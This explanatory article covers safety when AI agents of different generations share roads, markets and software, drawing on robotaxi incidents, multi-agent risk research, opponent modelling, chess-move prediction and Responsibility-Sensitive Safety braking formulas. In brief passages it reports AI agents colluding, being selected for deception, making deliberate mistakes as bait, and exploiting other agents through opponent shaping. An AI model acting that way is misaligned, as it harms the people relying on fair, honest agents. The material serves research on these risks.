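# Safety when AI agents of different generations and capabilities share one environment

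## What a mixed population of AI agents is

Automated agents of different ages, makers and abilities now share roads, markets and software. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, that turned right into the wrong lane and left a Tesla Cybercab, another company's robotaxi, stuck between it and a second Waymo. It is hard to tell whether the difference between the two makes of car contributed, because a third Waymo in the Cybercab's place might have been just as stuck. Most failures among unlike machines raise the same question, and answering it requires some definitions.

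An *agent* is a program that observes its surroundings and acts in them without a person approving each step. Researchers differ on how broadly to define the term. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as having a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce text) for reasoning and planning, plus modules for perception, action and memory. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) counts any active software component that fulfils some function, even the controller of a heating system. The broader definition includes trading programs, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and the bots that edit Wikipedia. These early systems are not modern AI, but they have the longest record of interacting with other machines.

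A *mixed population* is a set of agents that act in the same environment but differ in generation or capability. In a *uniform population*, every agent runs the same version of the same system. An agent's *generation* is the version of hardware, model or software it runs, dated by its release. A *legacy agent* is one still in use after its maker or a rival has released a more capable one. Capability is relative to a task, so the *stronger* of two agents is the one that does better at the task that brings them together, regardless of age.

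### How agents differ

Agents differ in what they perceive, how far ahead they plan, and how fast they react. A car with better cameras, or with a larger neural network behind the same cameras, may brake for a hazard that the car behind it has not detected, so the car behind does not predict the braking. A program that looks one move ahead will take a gap in traffic that a program looking ten moves ahead was keeping open. A trading program that reacts within microseconds can place and cancel an order before a program that checks prices once a second has detected it.

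They also differ in the messages they can interpret. A software agent may send a request in a format newer than the other agent's last update. Some messages are wordless, such as pulling over to the right, which another driver understands only if both follow the same rule. Sometimes the agents have no channel for messages, as when a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab blocked one another on a narrow Austin street (快科技, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, 2026).

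These abilities do not rise together. The fastest trading program may do no planning, and a language model that plans well may need a minute to answer. So a newer agent is not always a stronger one. A small, cheap model released this year can be worse at long tasks than the same developer's large model from last year, but better where a quick reply matters. Parts of a single agent can also differ in age. A car may run recent driving software on a computer from 2019, and neither date indicates how well it drives.

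### Why mixtures last

Hardware stays in use longer than the software written for it. About 4 million Teslas, built between roughly 2019 and 2023, have a driving computer called HW3. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told the company's shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026, that HW3 has only about one-eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4. Tesla had designed for a threefold gap. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data, and it limits how large a neural network the car can run in real time. Musk had already conceded in April that HW3 cars will never drive without supervision.

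Tesla has a cut-down release, FSD v14 Lite, for cars with the older HW3 hardware. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) mentions this release and Musk's suggestion of a discount for owners who bought the driving software and switch to a new car. A later version, V15, began to reach cars in North America on November 21, according to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). Owners of HW3 cars have no upgrade plan to wait for. Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) reports that shareholders ranked a question about free HW3 upgrades fifth for the October call, and that Tesla skipped it but answered lower-ranked questions.

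The 4 million figure is a count of computers, and not all of those cars drive themselves. 凤凰网科技 reports that Tesla had 1.7 million paying users of its driver assistance worldwide, across all its hardware. Those drivers supervise the car but do not approve each turn of the wheel, so the software still counts as an agent.

Organisations keep using older language models after adopting newer ones. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026), which draws on the AI systems the monitoring company observes in production, reports that adoption in March 2026 was 22% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their successors, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, were at similar levels. Teams had added the new models quickly, with Sonnet 4.6 reaching 17% in its first month, but had been slow to drop the old ones.

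Price also keeps populations mixed. Developers sell small models alongside large ones, and an owner with thousands of routine requests a day has good reason to send them to the cheaper small model. About 69% of companies use three or more models, according to Datadog (2026). One organisation can therefore contain a mixed population without any outside agents, although the figure does not show that the models interact, since a company may run each in a separate product.

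Owners usually upgrade their agents gradually, because switching every copy at once exposes all of them to any fault in the new version. Some upgrades are left incomplete by accident, as one was at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Mixing is hardest to eliminate when agents have different owners, because a company cannot update or retire a rival's agents. Waymo, for example, cannot update Tesla's Cybercabs.

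### What tests of single agents leave out

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the fullest account of how groups of AI agents go wrong, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complain that today's systems are "developed and tested in isolation". Each agent's surroundings include the other agents, so a test without them, or with only one fixed kind of them, leaves out part of what the agent will have to deal with.

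Game theory shows when an agent's safety depends on which other agents it meets. In rock-paper-scissors, one player's win is the other's loss. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, so a developer can establish how safe that strategy is without knowing who the opponent will be. Hammond and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee holds for two-player games of pure competition but fails where the players want the same thing. For example, suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road and both want to pass. They succeed if both keep left or both keep right, and they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Whether keeping right is safe therefore depends on what the other car does. If a car knows nothing about the other, the best it can guarantee is a 50% chance of passing, by choosing a side at random.

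Li and colleagues, who reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents, likewise hold that evaluations of single agents cannot predict the hazards of several together. They did not test this claim by experiment, but they did test whether single-agent benchmarks agree with one another. They ranked twelve models on each of four benchmarks, and agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A good result on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, even when it acts alone.

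Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by what the agents are after. *Miscoordination* is the failure of agents with the same goal to act together. *Conflict* is their term for agents with different goals that end up worse off than they need have been, and *collusion* for agents that cooperate where people want them to compete, for instance on price. Behind these lie seven risk factors:

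- information that one agent has and another lacks;
- network effects, such as errors that spread from agent to agent;
- selection pressures, which can favour aggressive or deceptive agents;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops;
- difficulties of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that only the group has;
- security weaknesses that come with having many agents.

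Differences between agents come up under several entries in that scheme rather than having their own. They appear most clearly under miscoordination, where Hammond and colleagues discuss strategies that each work alone but conflict when combined.

Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Microphysics* that an investigator cannot tell from a list of this kind which condition produced a given failure. They propose rebuilding the failure in a controlled setting and changing one condition at a time, including how similar the agents are.

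### The comparison with uniform populations

Two models of delivery robot might share a hospital corridor. When it meets another robot, the older model keeps to its left and the newer model keeps to its right. Two robots of the same model pass each other without trouble, but an old robot and a new one steer to the same side and collide. Testing each model only with others of the same model would not have revealed the problem.

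A failure is therefore due to the mixture only if neither an all-old nor an all-new population would have had it. Hammond and colleagues similarly limit multi-agent risks to those that would not arise in much the same way with a single AI system. For a failure in a mixed population, the possible results are:

| All old | All new | Mixed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | fails | the mixture |
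| fails | works | fails | a weakness of the old agents |
| works | fails | fails | a defect in the new version |
| fails | fails | fails | something that does not depend on the mixture |

The rule identifies what caused an error but doesn't assign blame. Even when the old agents' weakness caused the error, a stronger agent might have anticipated it and planned for it.

In the corridor, an upgrade can be dangerous while it is under way even if it starts and ends safely. Let $p$ be the share of new robots, and suppose that robots meet at random in a large population. The share of meetings between an old and a new robot is then $2p(1-p)$. This share is zero before and after the upgrade, 18% when 10% of the robots are new, and highest, at 50%, when half are new. The risk is also uneven, because at the 10% stage nine in ten of a new robot's meetings are with old robots, while only one in ten of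 an old robot's meetings are with new ones.

Hammond and colleagues tested a situation similar to the corridor with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 further on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. A separate model described a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind, and each copy chose a manoeuvre based on that description. The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the extra training.

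This is probably a mixture failure, but the experiment does not establish that. Hammond and colleagues report no runs with a uniform population, either two American-trained drivers or two Indian-trained ones, so the extra training may have made the models worse at the task regardless of their partner. The copies were also the same age and apparently equal in ability, and differed only in the convention they followed. Agents of different generations often differ in convention too, when a new version changes a rule that the old one still follows.

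Another of their experiments shows that a group can fail even when its members are identical. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in various styles, and after each rewrite they tested how many of ten factual questions per article the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A chain of different models might lose facts faster or slower.

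Most real agents fail only some of the time, so the rule has to compare failure rates. Suppose pairs of old robots collide in 4% of their meetings and pairs of new robots in 1%. If mixed pairs collide in 3%, the old robots' own weakness is enough to explain the collisions. Only a rate above 4% suggests that mixing the robots causes some of them.

Obtaining the uniform populations is the hard part. An all-old population often existed before the upgrade and left records, but the all-new one may exist only in simulation. Public roads have never had a uniform population of machines. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) observes that companies trained robotaxis to cope with erratic human drivers, and that the cars now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. One uniform population also can't substitute for another, so a mixture of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents would need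 a separate baseline for each model. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that Hammond and colleagues describe, separate populations of these models played a repeated game in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better by cooperating. The Claude agents cooperated 80–90% of the time, the GPT-4 agents began near 70% and declined, and the Gemini agents were often below 60%, although the models had started with similar capabilities.

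A uniform population is also risky, because identical agents can all fail at once. Suppose that two systems each break down on one day in a hundred. If their faults are independent, both are down on one day in ten thousand, but if they are copies with the same fault, both are down on one day in a hundred. The average number of breakdowns is the same, but when the copies fail, neither can take over for the other. Hammond and colleagues expect this risk to grow because many agents run on a few underlying models whose training data overlap. The protections they suggest include using a greater variety of models and introducing new ones gradually, both of which produce mixed populations.

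## Predicting a weaker agent's errors

Agents in a mixed population have to deal with one another's mistakes. A stronger agent can often plan around a weaker one's mistakes if it can predict when they will happen.

Suppose an older car sometimes brakes late. Perhaps its camera cannot see past a lorry, so it brakes late whenever it follows one. This is a *predictable error*, a mistake an agent makes regularly enough in a given situation for another agent to expect it. The car might instead brake late at one stop in fifty, with no pattern anyone can find. Other cars can learn how often this random noise occurs but cannot predict when, so they have to leave extra room every time. The late braking may also be deliberate, because the owner chose a setting that follows closely to save time. A deliberate choice can be as regular as an error, but it depends on what the owner gains. If other cars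 start leaving larger gaps, the car with the blind spot will still brake late behind lorries, while the owner in a hurry may pick a more aggressive setting.

### Inferring a counterpart's type

Many methods start from a list of *types*, the kinds of agent that a counterpart might be, each with its own expected behaviour. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) describes the agent using past interactions to estimate how probable each type is. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each type's earlier probability by the chance that this type would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

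For example, a new car may merge ahead of an older one that could brake promptly or late. Merging saves time and fuel worth 5 units, while a conflict, such as a collision, does 1,000 units of harm. The new car can check whether the older one has begun to slow by the time they are 30 metres apart.

| | Late-braking type | Prompt type |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of not slowing by 30 metres | 0.9 | 0.2 |
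| Chance of a conflict after merging | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected cost of merging | 10 | 0.1 |

Before any observation, the expected cost of merging is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 3.1 units. That is less than the 5 units saved, so the new car should merge. If the older car has not slowed by 30 metres, the probability that it is the late-braking type rises to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66$$

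The expected loss is now about 6.6 units, so the new car should wait. If the older car had slowed, the probability of the late type would have dropped to 5% and the expected loss to 0.6.

A car gains more on average by checking whether the older car slows before merging, even though it sometimes has to wait. A car that always merges gains an average of 1.9 units per encounter after subtracting losses from conflicts, while one that merges only when the older car slows gains 2.6. Conflicts also fall from 0.31% of encounters to 0.04%, assuming that whether the older car slows indicates nothing about the risk beyond that car's type.

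Most of the always-merging car's conflicts occur because some older cars brake late and others brake promptly. If all the older cars braked late, merging would lose 10 units on average, and a car with this information would always wait. If all of them braked promptly, it would merge and have a conflict in 0.01% of encounters. The rate reaches 0.31% only when both types are on the road and the new car does not check which type it has met.

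Small differences in risk can change the decision, and they are hard to measure. If late-braking cars caused a conflict in 0.7% of merges, the new car should merge even after seeing the older one fail to slow. Telling a 0.7% risk from a 1% risk takes thousands of recorded merges.

### Working with unknown partners

*Ad hoc teamwork* means working with unknown partners without prior agreement on roles or messages. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) set it as a challenge for AI research in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. One of their examples is a commercial software agent that must coordinate with legacy agents nobody can alter any more. They compare a good team player to a toolbox, with one tool for each class of teammate and a method for recognising which class is present. Bayes' rule is one such method.

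They also propose a way to compare two candidate agents. The tester picks a task and a team that can do it, removes one member at random, and puts each candidate in the empty place in turn. After many tasks and teams, the candidate whose teams scored higher is the better ad hoc partner. Unlike a single-agent benchmark, this procedure measures how well an agent works with varied teammates, although the result holds only for the pool of teammates the tester drew from.

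Stone and colleagues also summarise an analysis in which a strong agent can predict its weaker partner's error exactly. The two take turns at a slot machine with three arms, and both see every payout. The stronger agent knows each arm's average payout and can pull any arm. Its partner can pull only the two worse arms and always picks the one with the better average so far, so it can get stuck on the worst arm after a single unlucky draw.

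Suppose that the arms pay 10, 8 and 3 on average, and that the weaker agent has seen one payout of 1 from the second arm and one of 4 from the third. It will keep pulling the third. The stronger agent can pull the second arm instead of the first, giving up 2 units on average. If that pull pays 8, the second arm's observed average rises to 4.5, and the weaker agent switches to it, gaining about 5 units more per turn. This works without any message or update to the weaker agent. *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) develops the idea of a more knowledgeable agent that steers its partner towards the best joint result.

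### Modelling how a counterpart decides

A developer who has no ready list of types can derive one from a theory of how limited agents choose. In *level-k reasoning*, a player plans k steps of "what will they think I do". A level-0 player ignores the others. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write this as

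$$a^{(k)} = \arg\max_{s}\; u\left(s, a^{(k-1)}\right)$$

where $u(s, a)$ is the payoff from action $s$ when the other player chooses $a$.

In one of their games, two players each request between 50 and 70 units and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who requests exactly 1 less gets 8. A level-0 player requests 70, the largest amount. A level-1 player requests 68 and, with the bonus, collects 92 against a level-0 opponent. A level-2 player requests 66, and a level-10 player requests 50, which gets it only 50 against a level-0 opponent.

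A car that uses too many levels of reasoning about another car can be dangerous at a junction. An old car that holds its speed whatever happens is at level 0. A level-1 car gives way to it, but a level-2 car assumes the old car will give way, so it drives into the old car's path.

A player's behaviour does not always reveal its level of reasoning. When two players claim shares of the same ten items, the best response to any claim is to claim the rest. If a level-0 player claims three items, level 1 claims seven and level 2 claims three again. Zhang and Sarkar point out that an observer cannot distinguish level 0 from level 2 in such a game, although the two would react differently if the other player changed its behaviour.

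Level-k reasoning predicts a single action, but real agents vary. The *quantal response* rule, also called the logit rule, gives every action some probability and makes costlier mistakes rarer:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}}$$

Here $u(a)$ is the payoff from action $a$, the sum runs over all available actions, and $\lambda$ measures how precisely the agent chooses. At $\lambda = 0$ it picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it comes closer to always picking the best action. Suppose that an older car gets a payoff of 1 for braking in time, 0.8 for braking late and 0 for not braking:

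| λ | Brakes in time | Brakes late | Does not brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.004% |

A developer can estimate $\lambda$ by finding the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. Zhang and Sarkar combine the two theories by simulating opponents that respond to the level below their own, but with quantal errors.

The formula assumes that the weaker agent has some idea of how bad its mistakes are. This suits a hurried chess player better than a car with a poor camera. If the camera does not detect a pedestrian in dark clothing, the car will not brake, however serious the harm. Quantal response would predict that this error is very rare, so a developer has to measure directly how often the camera fails.

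### Learning errors from records: Maia

With enough records of another agent's decisions, a program can learn to predict its errors without a theory of why they occur. Maia is a chess engine trained to reproduce the moves of human players at a chosen rating, including their mistakes. The weaker agents here are people, but the same method could work on a program's recorded decisions.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether a weakened strong chess engine could predict weak players' moves. They limited Stockfish, a leading engine, to 15 different search depths. The reported versions matched human moves 33–41% of the time, and every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version was the best predictor. A new car is therefore unlikely to predict an old one well just by running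 its own planner with less time. The old car's software would be a much better guide, but its maker may not share it.

Maia began as nine neural networks, each trained on 12 million online chess games between players in one rating band, from 1100 to 1900, on a site where the average rating was about 1525. Each network predicted moves best for players rated near those it had learned from. The network for 1900-rated players had both the lowest accuracy, 46% on the moves of 1100-rated players, and the highest, 52.9% on the moves of players at its own level. Letting the networks search ahead, as engines do to play well, made their predictions 5–10 percentage points less accurate. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, though Maia predicted even large mistakes better than Leela, a strong engine that learned by playing against itself.

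*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games. It takes both players' ratings as input, so a user can keep the position fixed and see how the predicted move changes with skill (*Playing Dumb*, 2026). *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and tested it on 884,049 positions. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of the moves, compared with 55.9% for a rival called Allie, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia.

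Weaker chess players remain harder to predict. *Matilda* (2026) tested Maia-3 and found that it correctly predicted 52.1% of moves by players rated 900–1200 and 61.2% of moves by players rated 2500–2800. A position often has one or two good moves and many bad ones, so there are more moves that an error-prone player might choose.

Some errors look random only because the predictor lacks information. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that also uses the players' clocks to predict their moves. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when the player was nearly out of time. Shuffling the clock data removed 4.3 points of the latter gain, so most of it came from the clock. The comparison favours the new model somewhat, because Maia-3 was not trained on moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

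A car that relied only on the most likely action would be wrong far too often at 57% accuracy. The probability of the dangerous action matters more for safety. Maia's networks score every legal move, but the accuracy figures do not show how well those scores work for rare mistakes. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) also used Maia as a stand-in for a weak partner in chess partnership experiments.

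### How prediction fails

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed types, even when none of them fits. Suppose a third type of car slows for a speed-limit sign and then accelerates, so merging ahead of it leads to a conflict 10% of the time. The new car in the merging example sees it slow, gives the prompt type a probability of 95%, and merges because it estimates the expected loss at 0.6 units, when the true figure is 100. A developer can guard against this by adding an "unknown" type to the list. If the unknown type has a 2% prior, is as dangerous as the third type, and slows half the time, the estimated loss from merging ahead of a slowing car rises from 0.6 to 2.3 units. The new car would then still merge if doing so saved 5 units, but not if it saved only 2.

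A legacy agent can also change without notice when its owner installs an update. After an older car has slowed in time at ten encounters, the new car is almost certain that the older one is the prompt type. If an update then makes the older car brake late, the new car will keep merging for roughly 19 more encounters, each with a 1% risk of conflict. If the new car's software instead assumes a 1% chance of a change before every encounter, it starts waiting after the older car fails to slow in time three times in a row.

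*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested a similar change with language models. The models repeatedly chose between cooperating and acting selfishly, and the researchers changed the opponent's strategy partway through. The models recognised the switch but adapted more slowly than people did.

The counterpart may also adapt. If new cars always wait for a car that fails to slow, an older car whose software learns from experience may turn that error into a way of getting priority. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), researchers trained one language-model agent to influence how another learned. The trained agent exploited the other in competitive games and guided it to mutual benefit in cooperative ones. Some opponents make mistakes on purpose, as bait. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore argues that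 an agent needs protection from deception as well as from inaccuracies in its own model.

Small prediction errors grow when an agent plans far ahead. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, analysed an automated car planning around a human driver who looks only a few steps ahead and often chooses badly. Each wrong prediction moves the predicted traffic further from the real traffic, and the next prediction starts from there. In their bound on the car's losses, a constant bias grows by a factor of $l(l+1)/2$ after $l$ steps, and random scatter grows by the square root of that. By the tenth step, the bias is 55 times as large and the scatter about 7 times. A consistent error that the model has missed therefore adds more to the bound than noise of the same initial size. Planning further ahead improved the bound at first, because the car relied less on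 a rough estimate of what would follow the plan, but worsened it beyond a certain point.

### Limiting the stake on a prediction

An agent that acts on a prediction becomes vulnerable if the prediction is wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects rock will choose paper, and an opponent who anticipates this will win with scissors. *Exploitation* means gaining from another agent's predictable error at the expense of that agent or its owner. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed how to exploit an opponent in repeated two-player games of pure competition without risking a worse average result than cautious play guarantees. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

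Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain the method. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees it a certain average payoff against any opponent, and with an account that stands at zero. It then proceeds as follows:

1. If the opponent makes a move that gives the agent more than the guaranteed payoff in expectation, the agent adds the surplus, called a *gift*, to the account.
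2. Before the next round, it works out the best response to its model of the opponent, and how much that response could lose if the model is wrong.
3. If the account covers the possible loss, it plays the best response. Otherwise it returns to the equilibrium strategy.
4. After the round, it updates the account and the model.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, random play only breaks even, so the agent never builds up winnings it can afford to lose. It can therefore never safely exploit even an opponent who always chooses rock. If the game has a fourth option that loses one unit to each of the other three, an opponent who chooses it once gives the agent one unit. The agent may then risk that unit by playing paper when it expects rock. If the opponent plays scissors instead, the agent is back to zero, which is no worse than the break-even result that random play guarantees.

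The method needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for a game as large as full-scale poker. Jeary and Turrini adapt it by starting from an approximate strategy and protecting that strategy's worst-case payoff. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) discusses a simpler approach, in which the agent assumes that its model is right with some fixed probability and that otherwise the opponent responds as well as it can. For some settings, this makes the agent much less vulnerable and only slightly reduces its gains. Ganzfried (2025) judges in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information, such as poker.

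The guarantee does not carry over to traffic, where both drivers want to avoid a collision. For games that are not purely competitive, Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, weigh the agent's confidence in its prediction against a margin for the risk it will tolerate. Even so, past gains are a poor guide to how much a car may risk. Saving 1,000 units over 200 safe merges does not entitle a car to one conflict, because the people in the other car would bear part of the harm. A more cautious car could plan for the worst that the other might plausibly do, but it would merge less often.

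### Whether language models adjust to weaker agents

Several tests use a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100. The winner is the player whose number is closest to a set fraction of the average, often two-thirds. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) assigns a guess of 50 to level 0 and multiplies by the fraction for each further level. When the fraction is two-thirds, level 1 guesses about 33, level 2 guesses about 22, and the equilibrium is 0. People adjust to their opponents in this game. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) cites an experiment in which participants guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates.

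In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), researchers told 28 language models that their opponents in a guessing game were humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. Twenty-one models changed their guesses depending on the description, treating AI opponents as more rational than humans. The other seven were older or smaller models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, typically guessed 50 against all three types of opponent.

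Twelve of the models that adjusted typically guessed 0 against any AI, with the newer model mistakenly treating "AI" as a single type. Guessing 0 works among models that all guess 0, but not in a mixed population. In a large group of GPT-3.5 Turbo agents that all guess 50, the target is about 33, so a guess of 0 loses.

Language models often comment on their opponents. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the reasons models gave for nearly 32,000 moves and found that most involved some modelling of the opponent. However, the count depends on how opponent modelling is defined. One of the two AI systems that classified the reasons required an explicit hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, while the other accepted any reference to the opponent's past moves.

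Zhang and Sarkar tested whether such reasoning leads to the right move. Four language models played four games against opponents of levels 0 to 9. When they described the opponent's level, three of the models chose the right move in 71–93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 41–54%, mostly because it stopped reasoning one level short.

The researchers then replaced the description with 30 of the opponent's past moves. Against fairly consistent opponents, the models still chose correctly in 81–91% of trials of the money-request game. Their accuracy was 10–18% in an auction, where most wrong choices were off by one level, and under 3% in a bargaining game. They also did badly against the weakest opponent, the level-0 player. In their written reasoning they identified its action correctly, but they then went several steps too far in choosing their own.

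A stronger model had similar trouble inferring what an opponent believed. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs that update their beliefs by fixed rules. GPT-5.4 made better predictions and choices when told what the opponent actually believed. Asking it to write out its own beliefs in more depth, or to keep notes, did not consistently improve its predictions. Xie also trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict opponents' moves. Its predictions improved when it was told the opponent's type, but became less accurate when it had to infer the type from past play. Including training examples that omitted the type narrowed that gap, though not equally for all opponents.

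How much an agent gains from predicting an opponent's errors also depends on the kind of game. *GENSTRAT* (2026) compared language models on 50 newly generated games and found that reasoning about the opponent did not yet help in single deals. The leading models were ahead mainly where the best action depended on how the deal unfolded. A player who meets an opponent for one deal, with no memory of earlier ones, has little chance to learn that opponent's errors.

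## Assuming limits on what others will do

A car needs observations to predict another agent's errors, but it often has to act before it has any. A developer can instead assume limits on how other road users will behave, such as how hard they will brake, and program the car to stay safe as long as the others stay within those limits. The car then doesn't need to infer which type of agent it has met, as it would with Bayes' rule, and it can use the same limits for a model released yesterday.

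### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed the best-known rules of this kind, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and a car that refused to enter such positions could not drive on public roads. RSS therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, that a car following its rules should never cause a crash and should be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

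The word "reasonable" comes from tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Its *duty of care* requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. A driver who allowed for everything physically possible could not drive at all, so drivers allow for a reasonable worst case. RSS turns this into five rules:

- do not run into anyone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- treat right of way as something others give, not something to take;
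- take care where visibility is poor;
- avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

The first rule becomes a formula for the shortest safe gap between a car and the one ahead:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{accel}}\, \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2 a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{accel}}$ while it reacts. It then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means that a negative result counts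 as zero.

If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must start braking within its reaction time and continue until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that does this never hits a front car that keeps to its limit. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response either restores a safe gap or stops the rear car without contact. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes a 2023 proof of the same result using KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving machines.

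*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the method as treating every vehicle as a black box with a contract, so nobody needs to model how the other car makes decisions. A car can also apply the contract to its own software. The main driving program steers while the gap is safe, and a simpler program takes over and brakes when it is not. The main program can therefore be a neural network that nobody has been able to verify.

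### How better brakes make an old gap unsafe

Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The older one is behind, reacts in 1 second and brakes at 5 m/s². For simplicity, it does not accelerate while it reacts. If the car ahead also brakes at 5 m/s², the safe gap is

$$20 \times 1 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} - \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 20 \text{ m}$$

If a newer car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m instead of 40 m, and the safe gap becomes

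$$20 + 40 - 25 = 35 \text{ m}$$

The older car has not changed, but its 20 m gap is no longer enough. If the newer car makes an emergency stop, the older one hits it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

This failure comes from the mixture. If the newer car also takes 1 second to react, the gaps are:

| Car behind | Car ahead | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | 20 m |
| new | new | 20 m |
| old | new | 35 m |
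| new | old | 6.7 m |

A 20 m gap is safe when all the cars are old or all are new. It is unsafe only when an old car follows a new one, which is the case for a quarter of all pairs if half the cars are new and the order is random.

The original formula gives 5 m for a new car behind an old one, which is too short. It compares where the two cars stop, but a car with better brakes can hit the one ahead while both are still moving. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this omission and added a term for it, which gives the 6.7 m in the table.

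The older car could leave a 35 m gap, but longer gaps reduce traffic flow. If cars are 5 m long, a lane at this speed carries 2,880 cars an hour with 20 m gaps and 1,800 with 35 m gaps. Other drivers would also pull into the longer gaps. The newer car could instead limit its braking to 5 m/s², but it would then need 15 m more to stop for a child in the road. Koopman and colleagues also warn that too strict a limit on braking would cause more crashes of other kinds.

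A following car cannot tell how hard the car ahead can brake. Koopman and colleagues point out that owners fit better brakes and tyres after buying a car, and that even low tyre pressure can shorten a stop. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than about 10 m/s², but some on public roads probably can. The following car's own stopping distance may also be longer than assumed, because its brakes may be worn, wet or overheated.

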